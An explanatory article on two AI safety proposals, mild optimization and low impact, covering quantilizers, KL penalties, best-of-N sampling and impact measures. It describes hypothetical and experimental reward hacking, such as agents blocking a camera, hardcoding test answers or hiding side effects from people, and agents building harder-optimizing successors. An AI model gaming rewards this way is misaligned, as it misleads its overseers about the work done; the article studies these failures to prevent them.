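# Limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes and limiting how much it changes the world

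## What are the two limits, and how do they differ?

Mild optimization and low impact are two proposals for making a goal-directed AI system safer when its designers have failed to specify its goal exactly. The worry is that a capable system will follow a slightly wrong goal to results nobody intended. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for ever better or stranger solutions. Low impact means reaching a goal while changing little else in the world. Much of the vocabulary for both proposals dates from the mid-2010s.

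The stock example is painting cars pink. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a series of pages on such problems for the reference site Arbital. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked for an AI that could paint all cars pink without going on to turn everything within its reach into pink-painted cars. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses a single car instead. A human painter would know when the car was done and would know, without being told, not to run over the neighbour's dog on the way to the garage, but a machine would not automatically know either of these things.

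### Objectives and what they leave out

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, an introductory talk by Soares (2017), divides such an agent into two parts, using the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, whose job is to fill a cauldron with water. The first part is the objective, a function that gives every outcome a score. The second is a search, which goes through the available actions, predicts how well each will score, and outputs one that scores highly. Soares labelled the search "sorta-argmax" because a real program doesn't have time to check every action. The idealized version, which does have time, is a *maximizer*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score under its objective. An action's expected score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

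Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a *proxy objective*, a goal that only approximates what they want. In the car example, the proxy specifies a vehicle and a colour, but it has no term for the people standing between the painter and the car, or for whether the cheapest pink paint is poisonous.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and probably knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also holds electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot should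 avoid damaging.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes, people want more of each, and a resource constraint forces trade-offs among them. The robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This would increase the robot's score, so the state could not have been final.

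The paper's worked example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy includes only the first two, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. People end up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the proxy includes. A second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if the attributes left out of the proxy can fall far enough, provided that no attribute can go to infinity while overall utility stays acceptable.

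The most recent formal result, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns objectives that score an agent by outcomes alone. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed proxy tends to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one maximizing an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to increase that reward. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The result assumes that nearly all conceivable outcomes are far worse than the present state of affairs. That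 is plausible for an agent that can reach almost any outcome, but much less so for one that can only move a paintbrush.

### Why a bounded goal does not stop the agent

Capping the score does not by itself limit how hard an agent optimizes, because, as Arbital points out, the agent acts under uncertainty. If the objective is worth 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a second pink car adds nothing. But a plan with probability p of producing a pink car has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so maximizing the expected score means maximizing the probability of success. The agent therefore prefers a plan with probability 0.9999 to one with probability 0.999. The difference is only 0.0009, but nothing else enters the score.

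The probability that at least one car is pink never reaches 1. The camera that shows a pink car may be faulty, the paint may flake, or the object in the garage may not count as a car on some reading of the word. Each doubt gives the agent something more to do. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more unit of energy, the agent will use up all the energy there is. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that is the best plan under the 0-or-1 objective.

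Other authors give similar examples. In Soares's, a broom filling a cauldron is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full but keeps fetching water, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips and spends every resource it has on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were working.

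The argument assumes that the agent has spare resources and that its objective doesn't penalize using them. If the objective penalized each extra check, the agent would stop checking once the penalty exceeded the gain. But that penalty would be a new term added by the designers, and it would be what made the agent stop, not the ceiling. With the ceiling alone, the agent searches as hard as before, and its score still depends only on the car.

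Recent experiments also count against trusting a ceiling, though for a different reason. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents on a grid puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, they earned a bounded reward of at most 0.75 per episode for relieving three internal "needs". Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs directly. The agents learned the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On all 200 sampled layouts, some solution scored more than the maximum bounded reward, so a true maximizer would have solved the puzzle, but the learning algorithm failed to find that optimum. When each use of the action carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the puzzle in every run. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found that language models' behaviour looked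 bounded on the surface but drifted over long interactions towards increasing a single metric without limit.

### What each limit asks for

A mildly optimizing agent told to paint a car paints it, judges the job good enough and stops. As Arbital describes it, the agent does not try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Taylor and colleagues describe plans that are clever enough without being "maximally clever".

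Mildness is different from weakness. They wrote in 2016 that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that designers could rely on this less and less as systems improved. A closer model is a chess program whose designers limit how many moves it looks ahead so that a person can enjoy the game. Mildness is also different from accepting any plan that passes a threshold, since a drastic plan can pass it too.

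Low impact is about the car's surroundings. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is neither the task nor an intended consequence of it. A low-impact agent avoids large side effects in general, including those nobody thought to forbid. Intended consequences are still allowed. If the task is to build a house for a homeless family, Taylor and colleagues want the system to improve the family's life without stripping the neighbouring houses for materials. Likewise, the owner should be able to notice that the car is pink.

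Arbital's *Low impact* argues for limiting all large changes rather than only bad ones, because "bad" depends on the full complexity of human values and any list of forbidden effects will have gaps. "Changes less" may be a simpler idea that a system can learn from a manageable amount of training, though this was a hope rather than a finding. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argued that with low impact in place many otherwise unsafe goals become safe, even for a very powerful AI. The concern has since appeared in ordinary product documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, expects agents to fill in missing details of a task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

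### Where each limit sits in the agent

Soares's two pieces make the structural difference easy to see. Low impact is usually a change to the objective. The designers subtract a penalty from the task score, so that the agent ranks each action by

expected task score − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much a unit of impact costs. In the version that Arbital discusses, impact is the expected distance between the world after the agent's plan and the world if the agent had done nothing. The search stays as it was. The agent still picks the top-ranked action, and it puts as much effort into the second term as into the first.

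Mild optimization changes how the agent searches for a plan but not its objective. The agent may still score plans by the probability of a pink car, but it no longer has to choose the one with the highest score. A quantilizer, the best-known design, picks at random from the better options. This doesn't give the agent any reason to prefer a dry street to a flooded one.

Arbital's discussion of whether a low-impact agent would build a low-impact successor makes the same distinction, between "a feature of the utility function" and "the optimization style". An agent that values low impact has no obvious reason to build any other kind of successor, but the question would be much more pressing if low impact came only from the way the agent searches.

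The distinction between the two limits is not strict. Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, which rules plans out where a penalty would only lower their scores. Taylor and colleagues wonder whether mildness could become part of the goal. Even so, an impact budget limits how much a plan changes the world, while a limit on optimization concerns how hard the agent searches for the plan.

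### Four agents and one car

Designers can install either limit without the other, which gives four agents. All of them receive the same order for one pink car.

| | No limit on impact | Limit on impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard search** | Paints the car, then keeps working to make success more certain: more coats, more sensors, more pink cars, until it runs out of matter and energy. | Paints the car, then works just as hard to cancel every other change, for example by keeping people from noticing the new colour. |
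| **Mild search** | Takes a plan that is good enough and looks no further. Often this is a tin of paint and a brush. It may also be an easy plan with enormous effects, such as pink paint that copies itself. | Paints the car with little disturbance to anything else, accepts that some small effects remain, and stops. |

How hard an agent searches and how strictly its impact is limited are both matters of degree, so real designs would fall between these extremes. According to Arbital, designers should be able to set how mild an agent is with a parameter.

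The agent in the bottom right of the table is the one that might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop". Arbital also requires the goal itself to be small and clearly achievable, which is an unstated assumption of the table. An order to paint every car on Earth would strain both limits, because no plan for it is easy and none leaves the world much as it was.

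## Why did early research agendas list them as two separate open problems?

Early agendas listed low impact and mild optimization separately because researchers faced a different obstacle with each. They had several candidate formulas for low impact, all with serious drawbacks, but none for mild optimization, because they had no agreed way to measure how hard a system was optimizing. Low impact also had its own entry in a research agenda by 2014, while mild optimization did not get one until 2016.

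### Bostrom's two exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), whose disaster scenarios the later agendas set out to prevent. In one scenario, programmers ask an AI for a million paperclips, and it keeps recounting them for the same reason that Soares's broom keeps fetching water. Bostrom wrote that the AI might stop if its motivation system were "of a special kind", or if its final goal penalized strategies with excessively wide-ranging effects on the world. The penalty is essentially low impact. The "special kind" of motivation is vaguer, and mild optimization is only one candidate. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, suggests others, including risk aversion and short time horizons.

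Bostrom also proposed satisficing, in which an agent accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold. Taylor and colleagues describe a flaw that Bostrom himself acknowledged. Suppose a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would pass. Satisficing is safe only if the system comes across easy strategies before extreme ones.

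Bostrom called limited ambition "domesticity". He thought it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, because designers would have to settle every trade-off in every situation. Specifying its behaviour in one situation might be feasible, so designers could try to motivate it to act only on a small scale, in a narrow context and in a few ways. The standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

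John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, objected that an oracle might acquire vast resources to ensure its answers were correct. In the comments on *Superintelligence 14*, a later guide from the same reading group, one participant was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity easier than specifying values, given his own warnings about modest goals. Both objections concern effort, since a narrow goal doesn't limit how hard the system works on it, and domesticity didn't solve that problem.

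### Tolerating mistakes

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a MIRI agenda, set out three challenges: building agents that reliably pursue their goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure agents cooperate while programmers improve them. For the third challenge, the agenda called for "error-tolerant" designs because it treated early mistakes as inevitable. Low impact belongs under this challenge because an agent with a wrong goal does less damage if it changes little while pursuing that goal.

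Soares and Fallenstein kept Bostrom's label, "Domesticity", and posed low impact as a technical problem: how to give an agent a safe incentive to have a low impact. Their examples show why this is difficult. Telling an agent not to affect the physical world is a problem because its own memory chips are physical. If it may use only its own hardware, it might turn its motherboard into a radio. This example came from a real experiment, in which an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator instead used the tracks on a circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. The agent's behaviour also influences its programmers, who then affect the world in chaotic ways.

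These puzzles are all about what counts as an effect. Neither the agenda's section on error tolerance nor its section on specifying values includes a matching problem about how hard the agent should search. Soares and Fallenstein came close to one when they wrote that they expected simple penalties for manipulation and deception to fail, because an agent would cleverly avoid the technical definitions of those words. The same objection applies to a penalty on impact, and its strength depends on how hard the agent looks for a way around the definition. They preferred to remove the incentive to deceive altogether.

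### Sorting by failure or by remedy

In 2016, two lists of open problems divided the field in different ways. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and they sorted them by what had gone wrong. Two of their five problems, negative side effects and *reward hacking*, come from a wrong objective. Reward hacking means scoring highly on an objective in a way its designers did not want. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase to clean faster has caused a side effect, though it still cleans the office. If it instead switches off its vision so that it sees no mess, it has hacked its reward without cleaning the office.

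Amodei and colleagues thought side effects deserved a general treatment because they are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might transfer to the other. They noted that others had discussed a version of the problem informally under the name "low impact agents".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes strong optimization as a cause of reward hacking, but its sections on side effects and reward hacking don't pose mild optimization as a problem. In one example, a robot's success at cleaning usually rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. As one remedy, the paper considers capping the reward, which makes unlikely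 strategies with huge payoffs less attractive but doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

Reward hacking is therefore not the same as the failures that mild optimization prevents. The robot can cheat by closing its eyes, which takes hardly any search. Conversely, a robot that uses a city's electricity to check and recheck one clean office is optimizing far too hard, but it hasn't cheated.

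Yudkowsky's list of open problems for task-directed AI, from the same year, was organized by the properties designers would want, with separate headings for a safe impact measure and for mild optimization. Yudkowsky wrote that a mild optimizer should not try so hard that it finds every loophole in a definition of low impact, and should not approve of building other systems that optimize harder. The first requirement makes sense only if designers already have a definition of low impact and suspect that it has loopholes, so mild optimization was partly a way to compensate for flaws in that definition. Arbital records 13 alternative names for mild optimization, including "soft optimization" and "good-not-great optimization".

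Mild optimization probably didn't suit a list of problems that were ready for experiments. According to Arbital, the central difficulty was stopping an agent from handing its work to another system that optimizes harder, and this problem was hard to demonstrate in the machine learning systems of the time or in a toy problem. Arbital said progress would probably come mainly from the mathematics of idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

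### The wording of 2016

The agenda by Taylor and colleagues treats the two problems most fully. They said it overlapped with the list by Amodei and colleagues but covered broader and less explored topics. Their opening example is a machine learning system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, or it might multiply robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and damage the biosphere. The designers would like to ask for a cure "without doing anything drastic", but nobody knew how to write that as an objective.

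The agenda splits that wish into two questions. Under "impact measures", Taylor and colleagues asked what sorts of regularizers (extra terms in a score that discourage some unwanted property) would lead a system to pursue its goals "with minimal side effects". Under "mild optimization", they asked how to design systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard" and stop once they have achieved them pretty well. They assumed that the answer to the impact question would be a penalty, but left open what form the answer to the mildness question would take.

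Researchers working on impact could start from a formula that Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, which compares the agent's plan with doing nothing. Its main fault was that it counted intended consequences along with unintended ones, so an agent that built a house could lower its measured impact by keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues suggested separating the two by cause and effect, usually counting effects as intended if they follow from achieving the goal and as unintended otherwise. This rule can misclassify effects of either kind. A badly designed house may collapse, which nobody wants, even though the collapse follows from building it. Spending money on materials is acceptable, even though it doesn't follow from the finished house. Taylor and colleagues therefore also wanted the system to ask its operator about possible effects.

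Research on mild optimization was at an earlier stage. Some measures of something like optimizing ability existed, but Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to use one to penalize excessive optimization. The closest common practice was early stopping, in which developers end training before a model fits its training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking for a way to penalize displays of high intelligence without merely making the system stupid, so that it could still reach its goal quickly and with little waste.

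They also proposed an experiment in which researchers would build Atari-like games with glitches that a player could exploit only through a particularly clever sequence of actions. The researchers would then look for agent designs that score highly without using the glitches. An impact measure might not help in this test, because exploiting a glitch could leave the rest of the game undisturbed.

Another direction was to extend quantilization to cases where the reference distribution of actions is hard to specify. Progress on averting instrumental incentives, a separate topic in the agenda, would also help. If a system had no tendency to acquire more resources, designers might simply adjust its capabilities until its results were good enough.

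In their conclusion, Taylor and colleagues grouped the two limits with a third topic, "conservative concepts", which leave out strange borderline cases. For example, after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, a system should make a fairly average screwdriver, even if a minuscule one would be cheaper and still fit the definition it had learned. Taylor and colleagues expected all three topics to help people design advanced systems that "fail gracefully" and allow testing and modification while they run.

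The grouping makes sense if the designers expect the objective to contain a mistake. A conservative concept keeps the system close to familiar examples of its goal, so a gap in the definition matters less. The two limits reduce the harm if the definition is wrong anyway, and give people a better chance to notice and correct the error. The agenda's other topics have different purposes, such as helping people oversee a system or specify goals about the world instead of about sensor readings.

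### Three claims about using both limits

Arbital calls mild optimization "strongly complementary" to low impact. Its argument depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

**Each limit prevents failures that the other misses.** An agent that is only low-impact might go to extremes to cancel its side effects, and one that is only mild might pick an easy plan with enormous effects. Researchers could test this by building agents with one limit each and checking whether adding the other removes the remaining failures. The claim would be false if a well-designed version of one limit prevented all the failures by itself. Easy plans with large effects are common enough outside thought experiments like the pink cars. For example, a software agent with the right permissions can delete a company's files with one command.

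**Mild optimization makes a flawed impact measure less likely to fail.** According to Arbital, a hard optimizer searches through weird extremes for a way to lower its impact score a little further, which tends to break any measure with even a subtle flaw. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw, so that it changes a great deal but receives the lowest impact score. An agent that considers ten plans at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. For an agent that considers ten million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is more than 99.99%. If the agent ranks plans by measured impact, it will also choose the one that exploits the flaw. If Arbital is right, the harm from a given flawed measure should therefore rise as an agent searches harder.

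The calculation assumes that loopholes are rare. If they are among the first plans an agent considers, a mild search will find them too. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with rewards. Its method trains an agent on the reward for its next step, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. In one test on a grid, the designers wanted the agent to push a single box into a hole, but it could earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but those that optimized one step at a time did not. *MONA* notes that the method does nothing against one-step hacks, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers.

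**Redundant safeguards are wise when any one of them may be flawed.** Arbital appeals to a "basic security mindset", in which designers try to make each part safe on its own, then assume it might be flawed and make the rest of the system safe anyway. They should not tolerate known flaws or plan to rely on the fallback. Bostrom had already concluded that the question was which set of control methods suits a situation, not which single method is best.

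How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether the two fail together. If each limit fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. If every failure has a cause that breaks both limits, both fail one time in ten. Amodei and colleagues gave a similar warning about combining reward functions, since some bad behaviours may affect all of them at once. Both limits could fail together if, for example, an agent builds a second agent that has neither. Researchers could test whether the failures are independent by counting how often both limits fail in the same run.

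### What became of the pair

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, treated side effects and reward gaming as separate problems and paid particular attention to effects that are hard to reverse. The paper tested two learning algorithms, which learned to optimize the visible reward quite well but failed on problems of this kind. The failure was expected, because neither algorithm had a built-in mechanism for dealing with them.

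By 2025 the same division had reappeared under more practical names. Farquhar and colleagues surveyed the main strategies used against reward hacking, and the closest to low impact was limiting an agent's actions. Designers might let an agent that manages a data centre's workload act freely but only within a safe range, or prevent an agent that uses a computer from fully deleting a file. Farquhar and colleagues say such limits work in fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome. Limiting actions is narrower than low impact, which was supposed to cover effects that nobody had thought to forbid. The survey has no entry for a general impact measure, but it covers only reward hacking, so the omission is little evidence of whether researchers have given up on the idea.

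The survey lists two ways to limit optimization, regularization and quantilization. Developers already commonly use regularization: they stop training early, or they penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. If they are right, a model can stay close to its starting point and still do something disastrous, which is a reason to limit its effects separately. They object to quantilization because it is difficult to choose the right distribution and to decide how good is good enough. Taylor and colleagues had raised the problem of choosing the distribution nine years earlier.

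The idea of error tolerance has also lasted. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends it against Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry more about AIs with alien motivations. The essay argues that designers don't need to build systems with long-term goals they would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard". The aim is roughly to build systems that follow instructions in safe ways, which leaves much more room for error. Its author finds this most reassuring for AIs of intermediate capability, which human researchers are most directly responsible for making safe.

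## How can the strength of an agent's optimization be limited?

Several proposals for mild optimization start from a *base distribution* over actions, such as the actions humans or an untuned model would take. The agent may depart from it, within a limit, to score higher. *Optimization pressure* is the strength of the push towards high scores and away from the base distribution. Designers could also penalize the agent for using computing power or effort, although a search that uses little of either can still find a drastic plan.

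### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, proposed one such design in 2015. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction q of actions drawn from a base distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer if the base distribution reflects how likely people are to take each action.

To paint a car, a quantilizer might start from a base distribution of the plans that human painters would come up with, weighted by how often they would choose each one. It scores every plan by the proxy objective, here the probability of a pink car, and keeps only the highest-scoring plans that make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then draws one of these plans at random, in proportion to their weights. With q = 1, it keeps every plan and so imitates the painters. As q shrinks towards 0, it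 becomes a maximizer that can choose only among plans a painter might conceivably choose.

The random draw makes a guarantee possible. Write γ(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. After throwing away everything but a fraction q, the agent has to multiply what remains by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Hence Q(a) = γ(a)/q for an action above the cut, 0 for one below it, and something in between for an action that straddles it. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying by the cost and adding over all actions gives

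Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The designers only need reason to think that the expected cost under the base distribution is low, and can leave c unspecified.

Suppose the base distribution has 1,000 equally likely plans. The highest-scoring plan is a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none, so the expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution is 1 unit.

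| q | Plans left in the draw | Chance of the catastrophe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | certain | 1,000 |

The expected cost equals the bound in every row because the catastrophic action always ranks high enough to be among those the agent picks from. If it ranked 500th instead, an agent with q = 0.1 would never choose it.

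The example also shows the tradeoff in choosing q. Suppose the scores run evenly from 0.001 to 1, and the catastrophe does only 5 units of harm on the same scale, which the scores don't reflect. Imitation then has an average score of about 0.50 and an expected harm of 0.005. With q = 0.1, the average score is 0.95 and the expected harm is 0.05, for a net value of 0.90. Lowering q to 0.01 adds only 0.045 to the score but 0.45 to the expected harm, which brings the net value down to about 0.50, no better than imitation. A maximizer has a net value of −4. The best q depends on how much expected harm the base distribution carries, which designers would have to estimate.

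### When quantilizing is the best strategy

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal under a pessimistic assumption. Suppose the designers know only that the base distribution γ has an expected cost of at most k, and they want to keep the agent's expected cost at or below k/q whatever the cost function is. An adversary sees the agent's strategy and then chooses the costs. If the strategy takes some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, the adversary can assign a cost of k/γ(a) to that action and zero to all others. The base distribution's expected cost is then k, but the strategy's is more than k/q. To guarantee the limit, the agent must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score within these caps by giving the top-ranked actions their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1.

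The assumption that an adversary chooses the costs can be too pessimistic, because no adversary does so in the real world. If designers know that the hidden cost depends mainly on how much paint a plan uses, for example, they can penalize paint use and optimize harder. But a hard search can have much the same effect as an adversary, because it favours the plans whose scores are most inflated.

The guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees under different kinds of error. If the proxy can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a limited amount, quantilization has the best guarantee. If it can underrate them without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximization does better. If both errors are unlimited,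 only pure imitation has any guarantee.

In the last case, for example, ordinary human plans might carry large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits that cancel out on average. A quantilizer that discards some of the beneficial plans would lose some of the benefits that offset the harms. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

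A quantilizer also needs a base distribution it can sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using generative models to supply one, made up of outputs that people think are "normal" or "unlikely to lead to doom". It argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The simplest method is to generate plans until one ranks in the top fraction q, which takes 1/q attempts on average, or about 1,000 when q = 0.001.

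### A smooth version: reward minus a KL penalty

A quantilizer has a sharp cut-off, whereas the KL penalty that developers apply to language models is gradual. Its purpose in training from human feedback, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to keep a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The model looks for the distribution π that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

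where π₀ is the base distribution and β sets the price of departing from it. The KL divergence is the sum over all outputs x of π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x)). In other words, it is the average logarithm of the factor by which the model has changed an output's probability.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

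where r(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions match, so no distribution beats π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

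Suppose a model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an elaborate one 10% of the time, and the plain answer earns a reward of 0 and the elaborate one a reward of 1. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the elaborate answer's share rises to 23%. It rises to 86% with β = 0.25 and to above 99.9% with β = 0.1. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation, summarization and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

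KL divergence can also measure how far a quantilizer departs from its base distribution. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence is exactly log(1/q), or 2.3 in natural logarithms for q = 0.1. But a quantilizer caps how much more likely each single action can become, whereas a KL penalty limits an average, which a large change to one rare action barely affects. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose an agent raises the catastrophe's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and shrinks all the others equally. Its divergence is only 0.37, about a sixth of the quantilizer's, yet it chooses the catastrophe ten times as often as the quantilizer does.

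Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this weakness matters. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach any proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing an output with an enormous error on rare occasions. Its true utility is then no better than the base model's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

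"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an agent that does no better than its starting point, since the theorem is about a lost benefit, not necessarily harm. The failure can also occur without KL. Kwa and colleagues found the same split between heavy and light tails, under slightly stronger conditions, for an agent that picks at random among all outputs whose proxy reward passes a threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models, and the evidence mostly pointed to light tails. In one, they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify that much divergence. However, they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of true utility, and they warn that future sources of reward may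 have heavier tails.

### Best-of-N sampling

Computing the KL solution exactly is impractical for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation of a text. Best-of-N sampling is a similar method that takes less computation. The system draws N outputs from the base model, scores them with the proxy and returns the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't need to be retrained, and increasing N makes the optimization stronger.

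Best-of-N has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. The system can return an output only if it has drawn it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times its base probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution, which is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. With N = 10 and the 1,000 plans, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^10, just under 1 in 100. Best-of-N is simpler, but its average score is about 0.91, compared with the quantilizer's 0.95.

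Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a tighter limit on the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling, log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.4 for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100, so optimization pressure grows slowly as the number of samples rises. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that best-of-N produces essentially the same distribution as KL-penalized training on a reward transformed in a particular way that preserves its ranking. Best-of-N also offers the best available trade-off between KL divergence and how often its outputs beat the base model's.

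*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares two refinements of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scaled reward. The choice is nearly uniform when the scale is low and approaches ordinary best-of-N as the scale rises. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives upper bounds on how far soft best-of-N can move from the base model and how much true reward it can gain. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, draws a random number of outputs. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the exact KL solution with the same expected reward.

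Khalaf and colleagues also proved that, under common conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as pressure increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

Which pattern appears depends on where the proxy's errors lie, as Wahi shows in a small calculation with five possible outputs and a base model whose average true reward is 0.31. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-N then raises true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10 as N grows. In the other version, the proxy overrates a worthless output that the base model already produces half the time, and true reward falls from the start. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would return that output every time. Its guarantee would still hold, but the base model's expected loss is so high here that limiting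 the quantilizer to twice that loss gives no useful protection.

### Counting the limit in bits

Picking one item out of 1/q equally likely ones takes log₂(1/q) bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. According to one argument against quantilizers, a quantilizer and a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits score equally well, up to a fixed number of extra bits.

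The optimizer can match the quantilizer because some plan in the top fraction q has a short description. In a fixed pseudo-random list of plans sampled from the base distribution, about a fraction q belong to the top fraction q, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Its position in the list identifies it and takes about log₂(1/q) bits to state. The converse holds if the base distribution assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a plan that takes n bits to describe. The best n-bit plan then makes up about that share of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will choose that plan or one that scores at least as high.

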